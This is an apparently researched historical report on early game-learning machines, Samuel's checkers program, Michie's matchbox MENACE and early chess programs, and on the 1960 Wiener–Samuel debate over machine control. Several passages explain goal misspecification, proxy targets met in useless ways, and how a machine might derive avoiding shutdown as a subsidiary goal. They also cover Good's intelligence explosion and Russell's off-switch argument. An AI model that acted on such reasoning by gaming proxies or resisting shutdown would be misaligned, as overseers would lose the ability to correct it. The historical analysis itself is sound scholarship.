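| 1–7 | 3 wins, 4 losses | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 wins, 1 loss | at least 8 | better, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 wins, 2 losses | 8 | "tricky but beatable" |
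| 22–28 | 2 wins, 5 losses | at least 4 | "a better-than-average player" |

Alpha lost most often in the last seven games, when the program was playing its best. Beta was using formulas that Alpha had developed earlier, so Alpha's results measured only whether it was still improving on its recent play. People had to judge the program's strength by playing against it. The learning was fast but erratic. At least 20 features ranked first at some point, and two of them returned there with their signs reversed, so the program now counted as bad what it had counted as good, or vice versa.

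Samuel traced the trouble to several causes. When an opponent blundered, Alpha's score jumped and the program credited Alpha's formula, so he made the formula change less after a rise in score. New features had been dominating the formula on too little evidence, and he began adding them only once every 32 moves. Alpha had also been ignoring small changes in score, so it credited a spectacular capture to the position just before it and not to the quiet moves that had prepared it. Samuel let Alpha compare positions further apart, until the score had changed enough to count, though he admitted that this could assign the credit too early. He also stopped letting Beta copy Alpha after a single lucky win.

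In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and its weights were much steadier. The comparison is not quite fair, because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha for part of the time.

The program that memorized positions was good at openings and endings, while the one that adjusted its formula played a good middle game. After its first 28 games, the formula-adjusting program still couldn't win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a particular corner.

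### What the program could not learn

Samuel did not let the program change one weight, the one for having more pieces than the opponent. He assumed that a piece advantage was good and fixed the sign of that term himself. He wrote that with the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and that with practice "it can only learn to play a better and better give-away game".

This happens because Alpha uses delta to adjust its formula so that early scores agree with later ones. If the later scores rise whenever Alpha loses a piece, Alpha will learn which features of a position lead to losing pieces, as efficiently as it learned the reverse. Practice would then make it worse at ordinary checkers. Samuel noted that a programmer who didn't know the right sign could find it by testing. But someone would have to decide which test results counted as good, so the goal would still come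 from a person. Samuel regarded the sign as one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. He took a similar view of machines' goals in his published reply to Wiener's warning in 1960.

Samuel pointed out another gap in a footnote to his paper. If the aim is only to make earlier scores agree with later ones, a program can succeed by counting the squares on the board. The count is always 64, so delta is always zero and the formula looks perfect, even though it doesn't measure who is winning. Samuel wrote that the compulsory piece term prevented this, because the number of pieces changes during a game. This is an early example of a learning target that a program could meet in a useless way. Samuel found the problem by thinking about the target, before his program had ever done this.

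*How to build a game-learning machine and then teach it to play* (Gardner, 1962) introduced readers of *Scientific American* to learning machines, with Samuel's program as one of its examples. Gardner warned that such machines do what they have learned to do, not what they were told, and that their programmers soon no longer know what is inside them. The first point is partly true of Samuel's program, since he did not choose its weights. The second is not true of it, because the program regularly printed its leading features and their averages, which Samuel used to diagnose its faults.

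### How good the program was

In 1962 Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and people came to believe that a computer had beaten a master. An IBM publication called Nealey a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players, but he first won the state title in 1966, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer.

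The game was not very good. On his sixteenth move, Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row and let the program have a king for free. Schaeffer checked the game with Chinook, a much stronger checkers program, and found that the position had been a draw before that move. Nine moves later the program also made a serious mistake, and Nealey missed the chance to draw. He wrote afterwards that the machine had played a perfect ending. Evidently neither he nor Samuel had been able to check this.

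Nealey won the rematch, six games played by post, with one win and five draws. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (Samuel, 1967) reports that the world champion, Walter Hellman, beat the program in all four of their postal games in 1965, but drew a hurried game with it in person. At the 1966 world championship match, the program played four games each against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Samuel wrote that the program could not outplay the best human players.

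The story of the win over Nealey spread anyway. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. By 1979 *Omni* was telling readers that computers had been unbeatable at the game for several years. The IEEE Computer Society still credits the program with "championship level" play and says Nealey ranked fourth in the nation. Researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official why Canada's main research funder had rejected his checkers project, and the official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

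### Michie's matchboxes

Donald Michie, Turing's wartime colleague, had since become a geneticist in Edinburgh. In 1961 he described a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learned tic-tac-toe without a computer. He called it MENACE, for Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine.

MENACE always moved first, and it had one box for every position in which it might have to choose a move. Rotations and reflections of a position shared a box. Michie (1963) counted 287 distinct positions in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*. Other accounts give 288, and Scroggs (2015) gives 304 in *MENACE*. Oliver Child, a student who rebuilt the machine, also gives 304 in his Chalkdust article *Menace*. His count leaves out finished games and the last move, when only one square is free.

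Each colour of bead in a box stood for a possible move. To make MENACE's move, the operator found the right box, shook it and tilted it so that a V-shaped piece of card at the front caught one bead at random. The operator then left the box open until the end of the game. If MENACE lost, the operator removed the selected bead from each open box. After a draw, the operator added one extra bead of the same colour to each of these boxes, and after a win, three.

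This is a very simple form of reinforcement learning. The system tries something, receives a reward or a penalty for the result, and becomes more or less likely to do it again, all without being told which move was right.

The opening box shows the arithmetic. By symmetry there are only three different first moves (corner, side and centre), and the box starts with four beads for each, or 12 in all. If MENACE opens in a corner, its chance of doing so again changes like this:

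| Result of the game | Corner beads | All beads | Chance of a corner next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| before any game | 4 | 12 | 33% |
| win | 7 | 15 | 47% |
| draw | 5 | 13 | 38% |
| loss | 3 | 11 | 27% |

A loss affected MENACE's later moves more than its earlier ones. Boxes for its second move started with three beads of each colour, those for its third with two, and those for its fourth with one. The first time a move appeared in a lost game, it therefore lost a quarter of its beads if it was the opening move and all of them if it was the fourth. Michie reasoned that more recent choices were more likely to have caused the result. Samuel had faced the same problem of dividing up the credit.

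The tic-tac-toe position from the beginning of this report, where X can play 6, 7 or 9 and only 6 avoids a loss, would have had one of these last boxes, with one bead for each move. If MENACE plays 7 and loses, the bead for 7 is permanently removed. Once it has also lost with 9, it can only play 6, the same move minimax would choose, but it has learned this without looking ahead.

But what MENACE learns depends on its opponent. If MENACE plays 9 and its opponent carelessly replies at 7, MENACE wins and gets three more beads for 9. Five of the six beads in the box now stand for losing moves. Child saw this effect when he trained a computer version of MENACE against random play. It improved, but it still made irrational moves against him because it had learned from lucky wins.

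### Playing against the boxes

Michie's first tournament against MENACE lasted 220 games over two days. The machine lost easily at first but soon settled on corner openings, and after about 20 games it drew consistently. Michie then tried unsound moves to confuse it, which worked until it learned to answer them. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

Tic-tac-toe is a draw with correct play, so MENACE could win only because Michie was taking risks, and Gardner was generous to write that it had become "a master player". MENACE was also learning to beat Michie in particular. He explained that a learner explores much less of the game tree against an expert or someone who keeps to a set pattern than against an opponent who moves at random, and so learns much faster.

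When Child trained MENACE against a program that never lost, some boxes ran out of beads, including the opening box. MENACE can only draw or lose against such a program, so the opening box is empty as soon as losses outnumber draws by twelve. Under the rules, MENACE must then resign before making a move, even though it could draw from any of the three openings. The openings lose beads because of mistakes MENACE makes later in the game. Adding more beads keeps the box from running out, but each bead then has less effect and learning takes longer.

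Gardner's own machine mostly avoids the problem. He invented hexapawn, a game with three pawns a side on a board of nine squares, because a machine that plays it needs only 24 boxes. After a loss, the operator removes only the bead for the machine's last move. If a box is empty, every move from that position has lost, so the machine resigns and the operator removes the bead for the move that led there. The penalties therefore work back from the end of the game, much as minimax does, and never fall on a good opening just because a later move was bad. In one series the machine played perfectly after 36 games, of which it had lost 11.

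Gardner also pointed out that the best rule depends on what its designer wants. Removing losing moves is the quickest way to perfect play. A designer who wants to win as many of the first 25 games as possible might do better to add beads after wins as well, even though bad moves would then survive longer.

Michie later put his method on a Pegasus 2 computer, which could play both sides at about a game a second. When both sides learned, they played close to expert level after a few hundred games. A learner that faced only random moves never became infallible, probably because its rewards were so strong that it settled on moves too early and could not unlearn them.

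He therefore changed the program to judge each result against its recent average. A draw earned a reward if the program had usually been losing and a penalty if it had usually been winning. The original MENACE always got a bead for a draw, so it was less likely to try other moves that might win.

Michie's background showed when he compared each of MENACE's boxes to a habitat and the colours of its beads to varieties of one species, with the fittest variety usually displacing the rest (Narayanan, 2026, *Biology in machine intelligence*). MENACE was simple enough for anyone to watch one colour displace the others.

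### Why chess won't fit in matchboxes

MENACE works because tic-tac-toe has so few positions that the machine can encounter each one many times. Chess has so many that a machine visiting a million a second would need about 10^31 years to see each one once, and it would learn very little from a single visit. Gardner thought that chess was far too complex for matchboxes, even on the smallest board that allowed every kind of move.

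Better storage would not solve this, because a table learns about each position separately. If MENACE learns to block a row in one position, that does not help it block a row in another. Samuel's rote learning had the same limitation, which weakened its play in the middle game.

Samuel's formula applies what the program learns much more widely. If the program raises the weight on mobility after one game, it will score mobility differently in every later position. But the formula can express only what its features describe. It also adds the features up one by one, so it can't easily represent two features that matter only in combination. A strong back row might be worth much more when the opponent is about to get a king, for example, but a simple sum always counts it the same.

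By 1967 Samuel had found a compromise, following a suggestion by Arnold Griffith, a student at MIT. He divided the features into small groups and gave each group a table with an entry for every combination of values. A table for five features with three possible values each needs only 3^5, or 243, entries, while a single table for 27 such features would need 7.6 trillion. The outputs of the small tables fed into further tables, and the last of these gave the score.

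Samuel filled the tables by having the program go through recorded master games instead of playing its own. At each position, it compared its preferences with the master's move. After about 174,000 moves, and with almost no search, the tables rated the master's move above roughly 74 per cent of the alternatives. The old formula reached about 63 per cent and had stopped improving after some 50,000 moves. Learning from recorded games was much faster than learning from play, but it taught the program to prefer the masters' moves, whether or not they were right.

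The features still came from people. Samuel had consulted some of the best checkers players in the world and found that they couldn't explain most of what they knew, at least not in terms he could program. In 1959 he had hoped that the program might one day invent its own features, but in 1967 he wrote that this was as far off as ever.

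## Wiener and Samuel on whether learning machines escape control, 1959 to 1965

Samuel wrote every instruction in his checkers program, and it still learned to beat him. In December 1959, five months after Samuel published his results, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, told a scientific meeting in Chicago that machines of this kind could be dangerous. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), and in September it published a refutation by Samuel. Both men accepted that the program had outplayed its author, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether learning machines could escape human control.

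### Wiener's argument

Wiener argued that learning machines can outdo their programmers, that people may understand what a machine is doing only when it is too late to stop it, and that the goal they give it may differ from the one they intended. He entirely rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People took this belief to mean that a machine's makers would always control it and could step in whenever they liked.

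Wiener used checkers as evidence that machines can outdo their programmers. He wrote that a learning machine could clearly beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training (Samuel had reported eight or ten). People still chose the features that the machine could consider, but it set the weights itself and its tactics surprised its opponents. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because Samuel could still stop his program, print its weights and rewrite it, even though he could no longer say in advance how it would play.

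Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but argued that it could finish its task long before they did, even if it was faster but no more intelligent than they were. A driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before braking. Wiener also compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but send the brain no signals about their position, so the patients fall because they don't know when to correct themselves. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help people who don't know when to use it.

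People can intervene too late even when a machine works no faster than they can think. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns only after six months that he should have stopped making bottles. He gets the sales information he needs only after the machine has done the damage.

The factory is also given the wrong goal, since its owner wanted profit but asked for bottles. Wiener illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes an unpublished 1949 essay for *The New York Times* in which Wiener had already predicted that machines would do what people asked for, not what they should have asked for. He wrote it several years before Samuel's program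 learned anything, so this part of his argument did not depend on learning.

Wiener's conclusion became the best-known passage in the article. He warned that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started should first make certain that the "purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. The danger he described arises when the goal is wrong and people cannot correct it in time. People who can watch the machine and intervene in time can change a poor goal after the first bad result, and they have less reason to interfere if the goal is exactly right.

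### From tic-tac-toe to war

Wiener excluded tic-tac-toe from his argument because it has what he called a complete theory. A player can consider every possibility and prepare a defence against the opponent's best moves, so there is no need for a machine that learns the game. No one has a usable theory of this kind for chess, checkers, war or business.

Wiener doubted that perfect play was the right model for these contests. He wrote that Admiral Nelson beat the continental navies by correctly judging that they were inexperienced. If Nelson had assumed they would use the best possible strategy, the conflict would have been long and indecisive. Good players therefore study past games to find out what works against their actual opponents. Wiener's learning machine did the same, stopping play from time to time to look for the weights that best matched the games it had won.

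Samuel's program adjusted its weights during play instead, and it chose its moves by minimax, so it was closer to the theory of perfect play than Wiener acknowledged. Wiener's warning applies to both designs, because in each the weights come from experience and not directly from the programmer.

War worried Wiener most because a machine could not safely learn it from experience. Fighting enough nuclear wars to train the machine would probably kill everyone, and weapons would have changed too much for the old lessons to apply. Designers would have to train it on a war game instead, using rules that someone had written for deciding who won. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" by sacrificing the country's survival.

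Suppose a war game awards one point for each enemy city destroyed and subtracts one for each city lost. A plan that destroys 60 cities and loses 50 scores 10, while a truce scores 0, so a machine that maximizes points will choose the war. If its designers then subtract ten points for each city lost, the same plan scores −440 and the truce wins. But surrender, which scores 0, would also beat a defence that destroyed five enemy cities and lost one, which scores −5, because the designers didn't think to give any points for independence. These points are a proxy objective, like the count of open pairs in tic-tac-toe, where the designer can discover the mistake by losing a game.

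### Wiener's facts about chess and checkers

Wiener overstated how well machines played. In *Science* he credited learning machines with "a fair amateur game at chess". The strongest support for this was an IBM program that did not learn. In 1957 it played two games that other researchers called passable for an amateur. Dreyfus (1965) collected poorer results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a well-known chess program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, five months after Wiener's article.

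The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also quoted a stronger claim that Wiener made at a New York symposium in 1959, that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the correct textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Seymour Papert, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus had left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that the machines then went very wrong and committed "absurdities". Papert added that Wiener had been contrasting weak chess programs with strong checkers programs.

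This defence makes Wiener's view of chess more reasonable, but he made a worse mistake about checkers. In the same remarks, he said people already recognized that the checkers programs played better than a master up to the endgame. Samuel had made no such claim, and his program was still losing to the best players in 1966.

By 1964 Wiener had become more careful. In his last book he called chess machines "comparatively poor things" that seldom reached the level of a competent amateur. He repeated his friends' forecast that the machines would reach master class within 10 to 25 years, and a program earned a master's rating in 1983.

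The errors do little harm to his argument, which requires only that a machine can learn to beat the person who programmed it, as Samuel's program did. But the book adds that Samuel learned to beat the program again after some instruction and practice, which makes the example less alarming. He could recover because losing at checkers did him no harm and he could play as often as he liked. The program surprised its maker, but it is a poor example of a machine that its maker can't correct in time.

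### Samuel's refutation

Samuel wrote in *Science* on September 16, 1960, that "a machine is not a genie," in a passage reprinted in part in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, unless it malfunctions. Samuel, who had built the machine in question, was defending a belief that Wiener had attributed to the man in the street.

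Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or are "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer wrote. In his view, a machine can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. He wrote that to think otherwise is to believe in magic, or to believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines.

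Samuel's checkers program illustrates his point. He programmed it to treat having more pieces as good, and he supplied the method for deriving everything else from that goal. If the program then raised the weight on mobility, it did so only by following his rules for making early scores agree with later ones, though an observer might say that it wanted mobility.

The phrase "nothing comes out which has not been put in" was true of Samuel's program in the sense that the program followed its instructions. But it was false if it means that the programmer already knows whatever the machine will produce. The program's leading features kept changing in training, and Samuel had to print them out to see what it had learned.

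Wiener made the same distinction in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He accepted that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence, but denied that the designer must have foreseen its new habits. He argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, Samuel should have had no trouble winning. That does not follow, because Samuel could have known exactly how the program scored a position and still lost to a program that calculated faster and made fewer slips. The program's changing features are better evidence than Samuel's losses that he did not foresee its habits.

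### What each man still had to show

Samuel's 1959 example, a program that learns to lose pieces because one sign is reversed, supports both men. Samuel could point out that the program had no wish to lose and was doing what its programmer had specified. Wiener could say this was the problem, because the programmer wanted to win and more learning would take the program further from winning.

Samuel was explaining where a machine's goals come from, and he was right about the machines of 1960. But a goal can come entirely from a person and still be wrong. To show that such machines were safe, he would have had to show that people can state accurately what they want, that the intentions a machine derives from its instructions will stay within what people want, or that people will notice a mistake while they can still fix it. He could do this for checkers, because he knew which sign was right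 and could test it by playing.

Wiener still had to show that serious mismatches between the goals people gave machines and what they wanted were likely in practice, and that people would give such machines enough power to make the mistakes irreversible. His only real example of a learning machine was one whose designer had given it the right goal, and his other cases were hypothetical or came from stories. In 1964 he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union might be considering learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, but his only support was that he knew of nothing to contradict it.

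Samuel's reply is stronger against Wiener's second argument. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that the two are not completely compatible. A clever Greek slave, he argued, must often have controlled a less intelligent Roman master. He predicted that as machines became more capable, the machine rule Samuel Butler had imagined would come "nearer and nearer". But a Greek slave had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener did not explain how a machine would acquire any. Turing had not explained this either when he predicted in 1951 that machines would take control.

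Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions suggests one way a machine could come to avoid being switched off. A machine told to fetch water cannot fetch any after it has been switched off. If it can work this out, avoiding being switched off could become a subsidiary intention, derived from an ordinary goal by ordinary rules. The machine would not need a will of its own, and nobody would need to have intended the result. Samuel's checkers program could not have done this, because it represented only positions on a checkerboard.

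### Learning without a clear test

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that a learning machine could take on any task with a clear, objective test of success. Checkers has such a test, since it is clear who has won even when a player is unsure how to win. He contrasted this with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that walk away and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Winning has no meaning in such a game, so nobody can learn to win it.

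Most of what people want lies between the two, and a designer who wants a machine to learn it must first find a test for it. Wiener considered machine translation. In one possible test, one machine translates an English text into Danish and another translates the result back. If the final text does not mean the same as the original, at least one machine has failed. Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines could pass it if the first replaced each English word with a nonsense word and the second reversed the replacement, even though the intermediate text would not be Danish.

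He therefore recommended that an expert translator teach the machine and judge its work, much as Turing had wanted a schoolmaster to do. The expert could also choose among several versions of each sentence instead of correcting a finished text. In medicine, Wiener likewise wanted a machine to help pick out the signs that mattered and a doctor to complete the diagnosis. He warned that a closed system, with no doctor involved, would sooner or later cause "much ill health and many deaths".

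The expert gives people a chance to interfere, which Wiener had warned in 1960 they might lack. Wiener explained that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and changing course, and he would have hated to ride in the first automatic car without a handle for taking over. But an expert's judgment is limited by what the expert knows. Nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so no expert could teach a machine about it. For similar reasons, he thought failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, were useful against dangers that engineers understood but of little value against those they had not recognized.

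### Good and the machine that designs machines

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, made a different argument against Samuel's slogan. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he recalled how often people at computing conferences had said that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He wrote that the cliché had helped explain early computers to newcomers but had "begun to wear thin" now that computers played checkers and proved theorems.

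His main example was a proof that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The proof compares a triangle AOB, in which OA equals OB, with its mirror image, BOA. The two sides that meet at O match, and so does the angle between them, so the triangles are congruent and the angle at A equals the angle at B. Good considered this proof better than the one the programmers would have found.

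According to Papert, people found this proof by hand, before anyone had written a program. They were working through a set of rules for proving theorems that Marvin Minsky had proposed at a meeting in 1956, and the proof surprised them. As the story spread, people began to credit the proof to a computer. Dreyfus traced it back to Pappus, around the year 300, so it was not new. The example still supports Good's general point, because Minsky had written the rules and did not expect the proof they produced.

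Good also suggested, in a note, that people would say a machine had made a judgement when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such judgements to result from reinforcement, the training by reward that Michie used with his matchboxes. Good's definition covered decisions that designers might never fully understand, whereas Wiener worried that they would understand too late.

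Some people objected that machines can't have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. Good replied that a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive. The missile is also a good answer to Samuel, because it endangers people in its path even though it has no will.

Good was much more optimistic than Wiener. He imagined people building a machine with the potential of a human baby, educating it, teaching it about its own construction, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow and guessed it would happen in 1978. He worried most that several such machines might come into conflict, so he wanted a single one under the United Nations.

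Good developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

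That is a large proviso, because it implies that the designers would not already know how to control the machine, and if the machine were not docile, its advice on control would be of little use. On Samuel's account, each new machine in the series would still get its purposes from the first programmer. This is reassuring only if the first programmer got them right and every machine passed them on correctly.

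### How later readers took the warning

Wiener died in 1964. Samuel still held his view in March 1981, when he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on a Wiener paper from the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed but saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in Wiener's *Science* article. He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers would do a great deal of good.

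The many benefits computers had brought by 1981 were weak evidence about the kind of machine Wiener had warned about. Samuel himself noted that people used computers mainly to store and process information and that the automatic factory had still not been fully achieved. Few machines learned from experience, and even fewer could take irreversible actions based on what they had learned.

The same comments also show that the two men agreed on much. Samuel quoted Wiener's earlier view that machines threatened people only as a "material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and not through any independent will. He wrote that this view was still valid. A badly chosen goal is one of those shortcomings, and Samuel complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for it.

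Historians and journalists have often read Wiener as predicting that machines would rule. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the *Science* article as the symbolic beginning of a new view of people and machines, in a decade when automation and nuclear weapons frightened many people. Freethink compares Wiener with Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have prominently warned about the dangers of AI in recent years, and observes that his prophecies did not come true. That criticism is fair to the passage on slaves and masters, but less fair to the warning about purposes, in which Wiener told people what to check before they started a machine and gave no date for a disaster.

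Researchers in AI safety have mostly taken up Wiener's warning about purposes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell quoted it in *Human Compatible* (2019) and named an essay after it, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", in John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* (2019). Russell agreed with Wiener about the danger but proposed a different remedy. Wiener told people to be quite sure of the purpose, but Russell thought they never could be. He argued that designers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction.

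Suppose a machine calculates an 80 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to its user and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. If the machine acts at once, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. If it first lets the user switch it off, and the user does so only when the plan is bad, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8. The machine therefore does better by leaving the switch in the user's hands, though it would gain nothing by waiting if it were certain its plan was good.

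The advantage disappears if the user can't tell a good plan from a bad one. If the user switched the machine off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the machine would do better to act at once. Russell's remedy therefore depends on people understanding what a machine is about to do while they still have time to stop it. Wiener had doubted that they could.

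## Chess as a test of machine intelligence, 1956 to 1978

While Wiener and Samuel argued about whether people could control a learning machine, most people writing game programs in those years were asking whether a machine that played well was intelligent, and they chose chess to find out. Their field got its name, artificial intelligence, at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Over the next two decades, its chess programs went from losing to a ten-year-old to winning an open tournament against adults. By the end of the century, many researchers had decided that winning at chess showed much less than they had hoped.

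### Why researchers chose chess

Writers from Franklin to Goethe had used chess as a metaphor for war, politics and romance, and people had long admired good players. Chess was also popular among people who worked with computers. Ensmenger notes that several of IBM's first programmers were chess players, one of them a US Open champion, and that a 1965 article on hiring programmers advised employers to "look for the chess player". In his account, this community took for granted that anyone who had mastered chess was intelligent in general.

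Chess had practical advantages too. Players had recorded their games for generations in a notation that was easy to convert for a computer, so programmers had a large stock of openings, endings and master games for testing. They could also measure a program's progress by entering it in tournaments, where it could earn a rating as human players did. By the 1960s the US Chess Federation had adopted a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent.

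Skill at chess is some evidence of intelligence in a person, who has to learn the game with abilities that are also useful for other things. The same inference is weaker for a machine, which might play well by a method that is useless for anything else. Whether a machine's success means much therefore depends on how it chooses its moves, and the best-known chess researchers of the 1950s understood this.

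### A program that played for reasons

Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation wrote a chess program with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Simon believed that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But in their 1958 paper on the program, the three insisted that it should find good moves for the right reasons. According to Ensmenger, they valued computer chess only as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes".

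They therefore organized the program around goals that a chess teacher would recognize, such as keeping material balanced, controlling the centre and bringing pieces into play. Each goal had one routine that proposed moves and another that judged them. If White could win a pawn or bring out a knight, the material routine would propose the capture and the development routine would propose the knight move. The program ignored any move that served none of its goals. It then examined the consequences of the proposed moves and could take the first one that was good enough instead of comparing them all.

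Each move came with a purpose, so the program's choices were easy to explain. But it never considered a good move that its goals did not suggest, so opponents could easily play moves it had not anticipated. It lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Its longest-lasting contribution to computer chess was an early form of alpha-beta pruning, which had little to do with human thinking. Several other people, among them the computer scientist John McCarthy, seem to have thought of the technique independently.

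### Ten years to a world champion

On November 14, 1957, Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that in the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

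The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show why Simon and Newell were so confident. They argued that operations research had dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, while most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. A problem was ill-structured if its important elements were not numbers, as when an executive words a sick-leave policy; if its goal was vague, as in judging a school system; or if there was no practical procedure for solving it. Simon and Newell believed that programs could now handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee.

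Their main example was their own program for discovering proofs in logic. They admitted that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", and said of chess only that several machines had been programmed with its rudiments. Chess is a narrow test of their claim because it is ill-structured in only one of the three ways. Nobody has a practical procedure for perfect play, but a program can represent every position in numbers, and checkmate is an exact goal. A world champion program would therefore have shown little about whether machines could handle problems that lack these features, such as writing a sick-leave policy.

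According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, psychologists and mathematicians, including Richard Bellman, heavily criticized the speech. Bellman's own forecast about checkers also failed. One reply in the society's journal, *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, proposed a "Principle of Optimism", under which forecasters should never make negative predictions. Ten years after the speech, the best American program played like a weak club member. A computer did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997, forty years after the speech.

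### Seven moves at a time

Alex Bernstein, an IBM programmer and a keen chess player, had taken a more direct approach. With three colleagues he wrote a program for the IBM 704 in 1957 that played the whole game on a full board, and History of Information calls it the first complete chess program. It could beat an inexperienced opponent. (Its games were the ones that other researchers called passable for an amateur.)

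Bernstein used selective search, as Shannon had recommended. The program chose which moves to examine by going through a fixed list of questions. Was its king in check? Could it win material, or was it about to lose some? Could it castle, or develop a knight or bishop? The questions about immediate dangers came first, and the program stopped when it had seven plausible moves. It selected the opponent's replies in the same way, and repeated the process until it had looked four plies ahead.

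Bernstein's program searched seven moves at each of four plies, which led to 7^4, or 2,401, final positions. Searching all of the roughly 30 legal moves at each ply would have led to 30^4, or 810,000, about 337 times as many. The program took around eight minutes to choose a move. At that speed, a full-width search to the same depth would have taken nearly two days.

In 1956, researchers at Los Alamos had limited the search differently, by using a six-by-six board without bishops. Their program examined every legal move to a depth of four plies. It took about 12 minutes a move and beat a woman who had learned the rules a week earlier.

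Bernstein's program reduced its search by considering only seven moves, but it could leave out the best one, as Shannon had warned. If the list includes the best move 95 per cent of the time, the chance that it does so on all 40 of the program's moves in a game is 0.95^40, or about 13 per cent. Most omissions do little harm, because the second-best move is often nearly as good, but a single one can lose the game. The program selects the replies it expects in the same way, so it can also overlook a strong answer by its opponent.

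Alpha-beta pruning changes the comparison, as the formula from the beginning of this report shows:

| Search of four plies | Final positions to score |
|---|---|
| 7 plausible moves, no pruning | 2,401 |
| 30 legal moves, no pruning | 810,000 |
| 30 legal moves, pruning with perfect move ordering | 1,799 |
| 7 plausible moves, pruning with perfect move ordering | 97 |

With perfect move ordering, a program that used pruning could consider every legal move and still score fewer positions than Bernstein's did. Real programs order moves imperfectly, and one that combined pruning with a short list of moves could still look much deeper. But pruning removed the main reason for accepting the risk of a short list, and programmers took more than ten years to act on this.

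### Selective programs get better

Meanwhile, programmers tried to improve how their programs chose plausible moves. Between 1959 and 1962, Alan Kotok and four other MIT students, working under McCarthy, wrote a program for the IBM 7090 that used alpha-beta pruning and looked up to eight plies ahead. To reach that depth, it considered four moves at the first ply, three at the second, two at each of the next two, and one at each of the last four, for a total of only 48 lines of play. A move took between five and twenty minutes, and by 1962 the program had played parts of four games. Kotok compared its play to that of an amateur with about 100 games' experience.

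Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, read about this program in 1965 and set out to improve on it. Many years later he told Kotok that it would have played better if it had examined the seven best moves at each of the first two plies and stopped there. That would have given 49 lines, almost exactly as many as the program searched. Greenblatt argued that missing an obvious reply on the next move does more damage than failing to see eight plies ahead.

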